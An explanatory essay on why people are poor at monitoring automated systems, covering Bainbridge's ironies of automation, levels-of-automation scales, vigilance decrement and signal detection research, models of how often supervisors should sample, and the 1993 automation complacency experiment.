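# Why people are poor at monitoring automation, and what it means for joint human-machine action

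## What is left for people to do when work is automated

When a machine takes over a task, a person usually stays on to watch it. In an automated process plant, operators sit in a control room while computers keep the process at its targets, and for most of a shift they don't need to intervene. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, mentions one such plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. She connected this with skill, since operators who have kept their skills know they can take over if they must. Monitoring alone is dull, carries heavy responsibility, and gives operators no way to maintain the skills they would need to take over.

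Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine does the work and a person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes. An operator on a ship, for example, might tell a robot arm on the seabed to take a nut off a bolt, watch the arm on a screen, and take the controls if the nut sticks. The National Research Council, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), described a growing class of such jobs, which gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

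Monitoring is the part of the job in which a person checks the machine's behaviour, and the situation it is working in, for signs of an automation failure. Here, an automation failure means any case in which the machine acts wrongly, stops or misses something, so that a person has to step in. This includes cases where nothing is broken. For example, a cruise control has failed in this sense if it holds its speed as designed while a stalled lorry blocks the lane ahead.

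### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's paper deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She wrote that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove him from the system. She saw two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of operating trouble, though she conceded that people who had collected figures on this were reluctant to publish them because the figures were hard to interpret. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves him "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to how anyone will manage them.

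The operator must monitor the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced to do so.

Taking over from automation requires manual and cognitive skills, and both depend on practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output oscillate around the target. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring can end up performing like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process also depends on practice, because people build it by acting and seeing the result, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator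 who has to take over in the middle of an emergency does not have that time. Because the process is then behaving strangely and calls for unusual actions, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation leaves them with less skill and a heavier workload.

Bainbridge added that the first people to monitor an automated plant were its former manual operators, who brought their skill with them, whereas their successors will never have had that skill.

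Bainbridge argued for several reasons that monitoring is harder than it looks. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, the sustained readiness to detect rare signals, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is humanly impossible and that an automatic alarm must do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails, and an operator will not closely watch equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A decline in attention does not justify the word "impossible", and experiments are needed to establish how large the decline is and what causes it.

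Monitoring a computer is difficult even for an operator who pays full attention. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator is expected to check that it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, faster and by more exact criteria, he cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. And if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, it is unclear why human judgement should determine which of them to accept.

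This step is convincing when the quality of a decision is hard to judge from its result, but much less so when the result is plain. A driver, for example, can see the car cross the line without following the lane-keeping system's calculations. But even a visible result can come late. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously because automatic control can camouflage a developing fault by continually correcting for it. The readings stay normal until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the process may be beyond recovery.

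Together, these steps lead to the paper's central paradox. Automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone actively controlling the process could do. Operators also get less practice as the system becomes more reliable, so the most successful automation may need the most spending on training.

Bainbridge ran no experiment, and the night-shift plant is a one-sentence anecdote. Not all the studies she cited count against automation. Arye Ephrath found that a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Ephrath and Laurence Young found that people did better under manual control when they had only one control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they were busier. So the paper is best read as a set of connected predictions, some about memory and attention,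 which experiments can test, and some about the logic of asking a weaker judge to check a stronger one.

The predictions may not fully apply outside plants and cockpits. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors* to see what they imply for automated office work. They found familiar patterns, such as people losing process knowledge when they rely on a system that works. They also warned that most of this research concerns sensory and motor tasks, often in emergencies, and that its findings do not carry over directly to a clerk supervising a workflow program.

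### Describing how much the machine does

Bainbridge wrote of automation mostly as something a given operation has or lacks. In practice machines take over work by degrees, and researchers have built several scales to record how far they have gone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their arms, produced the best known. It has ten levels, which run as follows in the form that later authors mostly use:

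1. The person decides and does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
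9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
10. It decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person.

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the person chooses or agrees to it. From level 6, the machine acts unless somebody stops it, so work continues even when the person is not paying attention. From level 8, the person may not learn what the machine has done unless they ask.

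The list mostly grades choosing and acting, and barely covers the work that comes before a choice. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A machine can do much at one stage and little at another. A collision warning gathers and analyses information but leaves the braking to the driver. A simple thermostat-like controller acts on a single reading and analyses almost nothing. The degree of automation rises with both the number of stages a machine covers and its authority at each.

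SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, first issued a separate scale for road vehicles in 2014. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels: no driving automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full driving automation (5). The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip.

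At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the person is still the driver, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles, prints SAE's plain-language chart, under which drivers must "constantly supervise" the feature and steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. They must do this whether or not the car gives a warning.

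At Level 3 the system does all of the driving while it is on, including watching the road and responding to what appears there, so the person in the driver's seat need not look out for obstacles. ISO/SAE International (2021), the jointly published version of the same standard, gives the example of a feature that drives in dense traffic on controlled-access motorways. But the person must remain what the standard calls a fallback-ready user. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, explains that under the SAE definition the user must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to the system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures that affect driving. When either occurs, the user must take over in good time. Under an earlier edition of the standard, SAE International (2016), the system keeps driving for at least several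 seconds after its request. If the user still does nothing, the vehicle may take a measure such as stopping in its lane. At Levels 4 and 5 the system's safety no longer depends on a person being ready to take over.

The drafters wanted a sharp boundary between Levels 2 and 3. In an interview in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, one of them rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" and insisted that there are "no in-betweens". The boundary makes duties clear but gives little information about conduct, because the levels, according to SAE International, describe the role that the design expects of each party. A driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control runs is still, by definition, the driver, so a Level 2 label doesn't show whether anyone is watching the road.

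Intermediate automation is a general term for any arrangement in which the machine does much of the task but a person must still watch, approve or take over. It includes SAE Levels 2 and 3, levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, and levels 7 to 9 wherever an organisation still counts on somebody to catch the machine's mistakes. It excludes systems that only list options and systems that need no human fallback. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) records the hope that made such arrangements attractive, which was that leaving people part of the work would keep them involved. Whether partial involvement helps or creates the hardest job of all is an empirical question.

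### Monitoring as a chain

All these arrangements rely on a person to step in when the machine fails, which takes several steps that must all succeed. Suppose a Level 2 car starts to drift because the lane markings have worn away. The driver has to be looking at the road as the drift develops, notice it, and understand that the system has lost the lane and is not steering around something. He then has to decide to take the wheel and act before the car reaches the barrier.

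The difficulties Bainbridge describes affect different steps in an operator's response to a fault. Operators are less inclined to check a system that has worked reliably for a long time, and if the controller masks a fault, there is nothing for them to notice. Without a current picture of the process, they need time to understand the problem, and without practice they act late or clumsily.

A simplified calculation shows why the links matter together. The numbers are invented, and each gives the chance of success at a step once the earlier steps have succeeded. Say the person looks in time in 0.6 of failures, notices the problem in 0.8 of those, understands it in 0.9 of the cases noticed, and decides and acts in time in 0.7 of the cases understood. Then

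0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.30

and the person catches about 30% of failures. No single step looks hopeless. An investigator who examined only the cases in which the person had looked, noticed and understood would find someone who usually acts in time. To catch nine failures in ten, a person with equal success at all four steps would need a rate of about 0.97 at each.

By the same arithmetic, perfect understanding would raise the total only from 30% to 34%, whereas looking in time in 90% of failures would raise it to 45%. A dependable request to intervene, of the kind Level 3 assumes, would replace the first two links. If the request always came and the person always noticed it, the last two links would give a total of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. That figure assumes that someone who has stopped watching the road understands and acts as well as someone who is still watching, and it applies only to failures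 that the system itself detects.

Real monitoring is less orderly than a single pass through four steps. If a fault persists, the person has more chances to look. If the probability of looking is 0.6 each time, two independent chances give a 0.84 probability of looking at least once, although the second leaves less time to act. The rates also affect one another. A person who suspects trouble looks more often and recognises it sooner, while someone who has seen a thousand uneventful hours may do neither.

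## Detecting rare faults over a long watch

Bainbridge's claim that nobody can watch a quiet display effectively for much more than half an hour goes back to experiments that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War. Radar observers on British aircraft patrolling the Bay of Biscay had to pick out the small blips that marked German submarines, and they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies review of research on monitoring, describes these observers as well trained and obviously motivated.

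His Clock Test, published in 1948, was a simplified version of the radar operator's task. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step each second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the participant had to report it. Accounts of the signal rate differ. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives 12 signals in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's movements. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half hour, or 0.67%, and PsyToolkit, a website with a computer version of the test, also puts the original rate at just over half a percent. At any of these rates, there were at least 99 ordinary movements for every signal.

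Some participants watched for an hour and others for two. According to the National Academies, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour, then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, a term that also covers the slowing of responses as the watch goes on.

Later experiments found a similar curve. The loss is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies in which people watched for one simple visual signal. When the signal was stationary, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially over in about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals such as Mackworth's pointer, and Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes. He also criticized many experimenters for averaging detections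 over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the stretch where performance changes fastest. He added that few had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and that some participants did much better during the watch than in the preliminary test.

The smooth curve also describes a group average. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that it rarely fits one person's record well. The average loss levels off after about half an hour, but some people will have declined much sooner or hardly at all.

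### Seeing less or reporting less

A person who misses more signals late in a watch may have become worse at telling signals from ordinary events, or may be just as good at it but want more evidence before reporting one. Counting the signals they detect is not enough to determine which has happened.

False reports can help explain why people report fewer signals as a watch goes on. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that, at a 1961 symposium, the psychologist Donald Broadbent drew attention to studies in which false reports rose and fell with correct ones. If people were simply losing the ability to see the signal, their false reports should increase or at least hold steady. Broadbent suspected that they were becoming more cautious, and he explained the idea with signal detection theory.

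The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that a signal is present. Ordinary events mostly give little evidence and signals mostly give more, but the two ranges overlap, so the observer cannot always tell them apart. The observer sets a response criterion, a point on the scale of evidence, and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it. A report is a hit if a signal was there and a false alarm if not.

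Let H be the proportion of signals that the observer reports, and F the proportion of ordinary events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the evidence from signals and from ordinary events follows two bell curves of equal width, then

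d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is sensitivity, the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. It is zero for an unbiased observer and positive for a cautious one.

Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 80% in the first half hour to 65% in the last, while the false alarm rate falls from 5% to 2%.

- First half hour: d′ = 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.49, and c = −½(0.842 − 1.645) = 0.40.
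- Last half hour: d′ = 0.385 + 2.054 = 2.44, and c = −½(0.385 − 2.054) = 0.83.

The watcher can still tell signals from ordinary events about as well as before (sensitivity has hardly changed) but is much more reluctant to report a signal (the criterion has more than doubled).

Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that an observer may also miss signals by not attending to the display, whether by looking away or by thinking of something else. The two formulas do not capture these lapses. The observer reports nothing during a lapse, so both hits and false alarms fall. If the same watcher, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms while attentive, is inattentive for a fifth of the time, the overall rates become 64% and 4%, which give a d′ of 2.11 and a c of 0.70. An analyst would conclude that the watcher had become less sensitive and more cautious, though neither was true while they were attentive.

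### Why rare signals go unreported

Growing more cautious about reporting a signal can be a sensible response to how rare signals are. When prevalence (the share of inspected cases that contain a signal) is low, even fairly strong evidence comes more often from an odd-looking ordinary event than from a real signal, because ordinary events are so much more common.

An ideal observer would report a signal whenever the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of speaking up. Let p be the prevalence. The observer needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a signal is present than if it is absent. The best policy is to report a signal when this ratio exceeds

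β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

In a fuller version, the cost of each error also includes the lost benefit of the correct response. If the two bell curves have equal width, the criterion that corresponds to β is c = ln(β)/d′.

The table applies this rule to an observer with a d′ of 2.5, who is good at the task but not perfect.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Signals reported | False alarms per 1,000 cases |
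|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 89% | 53 |
| 1% | equal | 28% | 1 |
| 1% | 100 times greater | 90% | 105 |

When 1% of cases contain a signal and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, β is 99 and the ideal observer misses about seven signals in ten. This policy still produces the fewest errors. In 1,000 cases with ten signals, someone who never reported anything would make ten errors, and the ideal observer makes about eight. To find nine of the ten signals, the same observer would have to accept about 105 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

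An organisation can therefore cause misses without intending to. If operators get into trouble for stopping a production line when nothing is wrong, but usually not for overlooking a small fault, they are better off staying silent. More effort or better eyesight would do little to change that incentive.

People do respond to prevalence in roughly this way, so they miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. This is called the prevalence effect. Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun tested it in 1969. They showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one slightly larger disc. They varied the prevalence between 2% and 36%. As it rose, participants made more hits and more false alarms, which is what a laxer criterion produces. Over the watch, the criterion became somewhat stricter, especially where signals were rare, and d′ did not change.

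Part of the vigilance decrement may come from participants correcting a mistaken expectation about signal prevalence. Experimenters often let them practise with signals that come much more often than they will during the watch. Participants then start out expecting too many signals, and they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting one as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this explanation for the stricter criterion.

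However, the ideal observer is only a benchmark. Teichner objected that the theory assumes observers know exactly how probable signals are, which participants in a short experiment cannot know. A real operator may know even less about how often a machine fails.

### Does sensitivity fall at all?

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether a long watch also reduces sensitivity. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that year that only the criterion changed, but hits did not decline in their experiment, so they had no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to detect brief pauses in a moving clock hand and found that d′ fell steadily. In a 1970 review, Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which sensitivity did not fall and another group in which it did. Many of the studies in the second group used Jane Mackworth's clock.

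To reconcile these results, Raja Parasuraman argued in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In one of his experiments, some participants listened for a tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. Others heard a tone each time and listened for one that was slightly louder, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when participants had to remember the usual tone and the sounds came fast. An operator who has to remember a gauge's normal reading faces a similar demand on memory, which a line painted on the gauge at that reading would remove.

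A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues suggested that the problem was broader. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of the conditions. They measured effect size as the drop between the first and last periods of the watch divided by a measure of the variation in scores, and the average was 0.71. The average was 0.91 in seven conditions with slow events and no need to remember a standard, where Parasuraman's rule predicted no drop.

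Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016. Many vigilance tasks are so short or so easy that participants hardly ever give a false alarm. If someone then becomes more cautious, hits can fall, but false alarms can barely fall any further. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a stricter criterion then looks the same as a loss of sensitivity. For example, suppose the analyst has to enter the same minimum false-alarm rate, 0.5%, at the start and end of a watch. If hits fall from 80% to 65%, the calculated d′ falls from 3.42 to 2.96, even though the change could come entirely from caution.

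To test the argument, Thomson and his colleagues showed participants a series of words and asked them to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words were all everyday objects. For a second group, the researchers replaced some of the objects with creatures without four legs, which led to false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers analysed all the words together. But when they compared the four-legged creatures only with the other creatures, sensitivity held steady and participants had only become more cautious.

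Fraulini and colleagues disputed both the theory and the method of Thomson's group. Klein and Feltmate agree that the group ignored large parts of the experimental and theoretical literature. But they also report simulations in which A′, a popular alternative to d′, fell whenever the criterion moved away from neutral, even though the simulated observer's true sensitivity had not changed. A different measure performed well in the same simulations, so the choice of statistic can determine whether a study finds a loss of sensitivity.

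McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that relies less on counting false alarms. They varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and a loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because an observer who is not attending misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes over the watch. Others applied the method to a large data set that had earlier seemed to show falling sensitivity, and found lapses instead. Hemmerich and colleagues conclude that only criterion shifts and lapses have appeared reliably in later studies of this kind.

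The evidence is therefore strongest for greater caution, and the case for lapses has grown. Sensitivity may still fall in fast tasks that rely on memory, where Parasuraman found a decline by having participants rate their confidence in each answer. Klein and Feltmate think the loss shouldn't be dismissed altogether, and they want researchers to repeat the older comparisons of task types with methods that avoid the artefact. Lapses are a particular problem for someone designing a monitoring job, because making a fault easier to see does little for a person who isn't looking.

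### Explanations of the decline

Signal detection theory describes how performance changes but does not explain why. Psychologists have proposed several causes, which lead to different predictions about what should lessen or worsen the decline.

Those who favour resource depletion think watching is hard work because the observer has to keep making difficult discriminations, which uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it recovers. More demanding tasks should therefore produce a steeper decline, and several experiments have found that they do. Sleep loss makes the decline worse. People also do worse when events arrive irregularly, so that they cannot rest between them.

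One of Mackworth's conditions is difficult to explain this way. Participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall, but Shalev reports that their performance rose sharply when the message arrived. They had not rested, so an exhausted capacity should have stayed exhausted. A defender of the theory could answer that people keep some capacity in reserve. One version of the theory identifies this reserve as glycogen, a form of glucose stored in the brain's support cells. That might also explain why some studies found that low blood sugar did not affect sustained attention. Hemmerich and colleagues say that glycogen's causal role still needs evidence.

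Other psychologists think performance declines because watching is too undemanding. On this view, known as mindlessness or underload, monotony leads to boredom, and attention drifts from the task to private thoughts. A more varied or engaging task should reduce the decline, whereas depletion theory predicts that extra demands will increase it. In some experiments, people did perform better when the task was more varied, and they reported more stray thoughts as time went on. But many experiments have found a steeper decline in harder tasks, which counts against underload as a general explanation. In 1981, Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until detection became automatic, and performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. This also counts against underload, which seems to predict a large decline because an automatic task leaves plenty of room for stray thoughts.

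The resource-control account combines parts of both. It assumes that mental capacity stays the same throughout the watch and that the mind wanders unless something prevents it. Executive control, the ability to keep attention on a chosen task, weakens with time, so more and more capacity goes to stray thoughts. If this is right, performance on separate tests of executive control should decline during the watch, and the people whose control declines most should also be those whose detection declines most. The evidence so far is modest. One study found a small relationship of this kind, and another found no decline in executive control. The account also explains the loss of control only vaguely, as people settling into less effortful ways of working once they learn that signals are rare.

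According to the opportunity-cost account, people continually weigh the value of the present task against other things they could be doing or thinking about, usually without being aware of it. If so, the decline should depend on incentives even when the task stays the same. Rewards do improve performance, but only briefly. In one study, people reading mammograms for signs of cancer showed no loss of sensitivity over time, and Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the high stakes may be why. But the wartime radar observers also had a great deal at stake, and they still missed more submarines as their watches went on. Supporters could say that the observers were tired or had come to expect an empty sea, but if supporters can always add another hidden cost or benefit, no result can count against the account.

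The overload and underload explanations would conflict less if both extremes were harmful. A recent study found that performance declined markedly under low and high mental load but not in between, though later work did not always reproduce the result. Klein and Feltmate describe a decline in the responses of jumping spiders much like the one in people, and caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Theories that rely on boredom or daydreaming do not obviously apply to spiders, though the decline in spiders may have a different cause.

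Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the findings, and think several causes usually operate at once. That is plausible, but it makes prediction difficult, because whether an extra task would help a bored operator or overload them depends on which cause dominates in that job.

### From laboratory tasks to real watches

Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of experiments that impose a tedious task on people who have no interest in it. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that laboratory tasks are artificial but point to similar declines elsewhere, including in military monitoring and surveillance. They also report that studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers become worse at detecting critical events over time, even under realistic conditions. This last finding is the most relevant to a driver supervising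 a Level 2 car, and it suggests that the danger of a crash is not enough to keep attention steady.

Still, the size of a decrement in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in real work. Many recent experiments last only minutes. In one task that Skinner and Giesbrecht recommend, people watch a stream of images and respond to the one in ten that stays on screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Performance drops within about three minutes. Shalev considers it an open question whether such rapid declines are the same phenomenon as those that develop over an hour.

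Detection also depends on how long the signal lasts. Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment, but Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. Many machine faults also last. A tank that is too hot usually stays too hot until someone acts, so the operator has more than one chance to notice it.

Real displays are also more complicated than a clock face. In experiments in the 1960s, Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal. According to the National Academies, performance declined little or not at all, even over several hours, but participants missed many signals from the beginning. Performance can therefore be steady but poor. With only three displays, however, Jerison found that performance began to fall from the first signal. Researchers have not explained why complexity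 helps in some experiments and harms in others.

Laboratory tasks differ most from real work in how often signals occur. Experimenters need enough signals to calculate a detection rate, so they present several an hour, whereas a reliable machine may run for months without a serious fault. If one case in 10,000 contained a signal, and misses and false alarms were equally bad, the ideal observer with a d′ of 2.5 would report fewer than 1% of signals. Even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer would report only about 28%. These figures are theoretical, because an experiment with so few signals would take far too long to run. They also assume that the observer inspects every case, but operators with other work to do may not be looking when the fault appears.

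## How often people look at a machine they trust

An operator with other work cannot watch a machine all the time, because each look takes attention away from that work. The operator therefore chooses how long to leave between looks, usually without being aware of choosing. If a fault starts and does its damage between two looks, the operator misses it, however alert they are when they look.

Researchers call it automation complacency when people check an automated process less often than some standard requires, and so miss failures or notice them late. The term is contentious because it assumes there is a right number of checks, and counting missed failures does not by itself establish what that number is.

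### The best interval between looks

In the 1960s the psychologist John Senders proposed that a person keeping track of a gauge must look at it as often as a theorem from communications engineering requires. Under this theorem, the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, reconstructing a varying signal from separate readings takes at least 2W readings a second, where W is the signal's bandwidth, the highest frequency it contains. If the pointer's fastest swings take ten seconds, W is 0.1 cycles a second and the person must look at least once every five seconds.

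By this rule, three gauges with bandwidths of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02 cycles a second together need 2 × 0.17 = 0.34 looks a second. If each look lasts a second, the operator spends about a third of the time on them. Adding faster gauges soon requires more time than the operator has.

Senders tested the rule on five students who monitored a bank of instruments. They looked more often at the faster instruments, broadly as he had predicted, but they looked at the slow ones more often than necessary and the fast ones less often than necessary. He later extended the theory to account for what the person last saw, since a pointer near its limit should be checked again sooner than one in the middle of the scale.

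The rule has a more serious gap for a supervisor of automation. A controller that works well holds its gauge almost still, so W is close to zero and, by the rule, the operator hardly ever needs to look. But the rule only covers a signal that keeps varying in the same way, and a sudden failure changes how the signal varies. The rule also leaves out the time and attention a look takes and the harm a late discovery can do.

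Sheridan (1970) built the model in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* around those costs. The supervisor resets the controls at every look, using the best information available at that moment, and the settings then fit the process less and less well as it drifts. Before each look, the supervisor can estimate how much new information is likely to improve the settings and compare that gain with the cost of looking. The best waiting time is the one with the highest expected payoff.

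A simpler version deals only with failures. Suppose the operator looks every T seconds, each look costs k, failures arrive at an average rate of λ per second, and each second of delay in finding one costs L. The looks cost k/T per second. A failure is equally likely to start at any point between two looks, so it waits T/2 on average, and delays cost λLT/2 per second. The total is

C(T) = k/T + λLT/2

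Longer intervals reduce the first term and raise the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −k/T² + λL/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2k/λL)

This assumes that a failure persists until somebody sees it, that a look always reveals it, and that failures are rare compared with looks.

Suppose a machine fails once every 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, and each second of delay in noticing the failure does 80 times as much harm as a look. The best interval between looks is √(2 × 36,000/80) = 30 seconds. If the machine failed 100 times less often, the best interval would be only 10 times longer, or 300 seconds. So people should look less often at a more reliable machine, and doing so is not a sign of carelessness. The best interval also depends on workload, and doubles if a second task makes each look four times as harmful.

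These intervals are dangerous if a failure has to be caught quickly. Suppose the operator must see a failure within 10 seconds of its start. The operator will then catch only failures that start less than 10 seconds before the next look. That is a third of failures if the operator looks every 30 seconds, and one in thirty if the operator looks every 300 seconds.

| Machine fails once every | Interval between looks | Failures caught within 10 seconds | Failures missed in 1,000 hours |
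|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 30 seconds | 33% | about 67 |
| 1,000 hours | 300 seconds | 3% | about 1 |

The operator of the more reliable machine misses nearly every failure, but the machine still causes far less trouble because it rarely fails. Someone investigating a missed failure would find that the operator had not looked at the machine for minutes.

The square-root formula is also the wrong one to use when there is a deadline, because it charges for delay by the second. Let w be the time allowed and M the cost of missing a failure. If T is longer than w, the operator catches a share w/T of failures, and the total cost per second becomes

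k/T + λM(1 − w/T) = λM + (k − λMw)/T

If λMw is greater than k, shortening the interval always helps until T equals w, when every failure is caught. If λMw is less than k, it is best never to look. With a 10-second limit, looking at the machine that fails every 10 hours is worthwhile if a missed failure is worse than the effort of 3,600 looks. For the machine that fails every 1,000 hours, the threshold is 360,000 looks, or 100 hours of attention at one second per look. A serious car crash is worse than that, so a driver supervising a Level 2 system ought to keep looking every few seconds, even if the system rarely fails.

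People sometimes check too often. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly wandering quantity and chose when to sample it. They were penalized both for sampling and for the gap between their setting and the true value. One of their consistent mistakes was to avoid long intervals between samples even when those were best.

An operator outside the laboratory also has to guess the failure rate. A machine that fails once every 33 hours on average has about a 5% chance of running for 100 hours without failing, so a run that long does not rule out such a failure rate. And the rate can change. Tan et al. describe automation that gets worse with no outward sign, so operators must infer the decline from a few scattered errors while doing the task.

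### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence of complacency comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people took part in two experiments with a simulated cockpit on a personal computer. In the first experiment, they simultaneously kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady, and supervised an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. In the second, they only supervised the automatic system.

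*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the method in more detail, with 24 adults. The pointers on four gauges normally fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one pointer moved off centre. Usually the automation detected this, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

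In the constant-reliability condition, the system caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) throughout for half the participants and 9 (56%) for the other half. (A later review gives the lower figure as 52%.) In the variable-reliability condition, the system switched between the high and low rates every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told participants that the gauges were now automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks, but that the automation was not completely reliable and they had to catch any faults it missed.

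*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, reports that people detected 82% of automation failures when the automation's reliability varied and 33% when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes under automation. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught nearly all the failures in both conditions.

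Each fault lasted ten seconds, so these percentages can be converted into rough looking rates. If looks were evenly spaced and every look during a fault detected it, a person would have caught 33% of failures by looking every 30 seconds and 82% by looking every 12 seconds. But the experimenters did not measure how often participants looked, and they may have looked more often without noticing the fault.

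The early version also ruled out several simpler explanations. Both groups had been about equally good at watching the gauges by hand. They responded equally fast to the failures they detected, so the group that caught more failures had not traded speed for accuracy. They also did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so that group had not caught more by neglecting its other work.

The absolute level of reliability made no significant difference, which was the least expected result. Participants whose automation missed seven faults in ten minutes did no better than those whose automation missed two. Under the square-root formula, the first group should have looked almost twice as often as the second, since √(7/2) is about 1.9.

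Parasuraman and his co-workers had predicted that people would monitor a machine less closely if its behaviour stayed constant. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that this view hardens each time the device behaves the same way. A system that kept changing would prevent this. The prediction was correct, but the experiment did not measure what participants believed, so Langer's mechanism may not be the reason. A rational observer might look more at a changing machine for a different reason, because each look helps to determine its current state.

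Participants' own misses could have helped hide the low reliability. The display moved the pointer back to the centre after a correct response, but an unnoticed fault simply went away. Someone who caught a third of the failures would have seen the 87.5% system handle 14 faults in ten minutes and miss, on average, fewer than one, which looks like 95% reliability. The 56% system would have seemed about 80% reliable. Checking a machine less often makes it appear more reliable, which leads people to check it even less.

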